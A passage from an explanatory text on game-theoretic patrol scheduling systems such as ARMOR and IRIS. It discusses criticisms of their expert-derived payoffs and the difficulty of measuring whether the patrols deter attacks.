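Critics can question ARMOR's payoffs, which come from interviews with security experts. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that game-theoretic models can be very sensitive to errors in the payoffs. To test this, they multiplied the police's losses from successful attacks by four. The schedule did not change with one or three checkpoints, and it changed slightly with two.

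This is less reassuring than it seems, because the attacker's payoffs matter much more than the defender's. If the attacker in the three-target example valued target 3 at 6 instead of 4, a defender who kept the coverage at (5/9, 4/9, 0) would lose 6, while the best coverage would limit the loss to about 5.1.

Planners can allow for errors with a safety margin or a method such as MATCH. Where attacks are frequent, as with fare evasion and poaching, they can also learn the payoffs.

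The second criticism is that nobody can tell whether the patrols prevent attacks. Taylor and colleagues explain that measuring deterrence would require knowing how many attacks did not happen. They say that switching the system on and off at an airport to compare days would be impractical at best and unethical at worst. The data that might help are often classified.

*Security Applications* (2009), by the developers of ARMOR and IRIS, adds that laboratory experiments are a poor substitute because they leave out parts of the real problem. Field trials in other settings have the same weakness, since a person deciding whether to buy a $1.50 ticket has little in common with a terrorist who may plan a single attack for months.

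Taylor and colleagues reply that no single test can settle the matter, so an agency should combine model calculations, experiments with people, field records and expert reviews. Security agencies already accept softer evidence than computer scientists do. A US aviation study ranked seven ways of evaluating airport security and put averaging expert opinions first.
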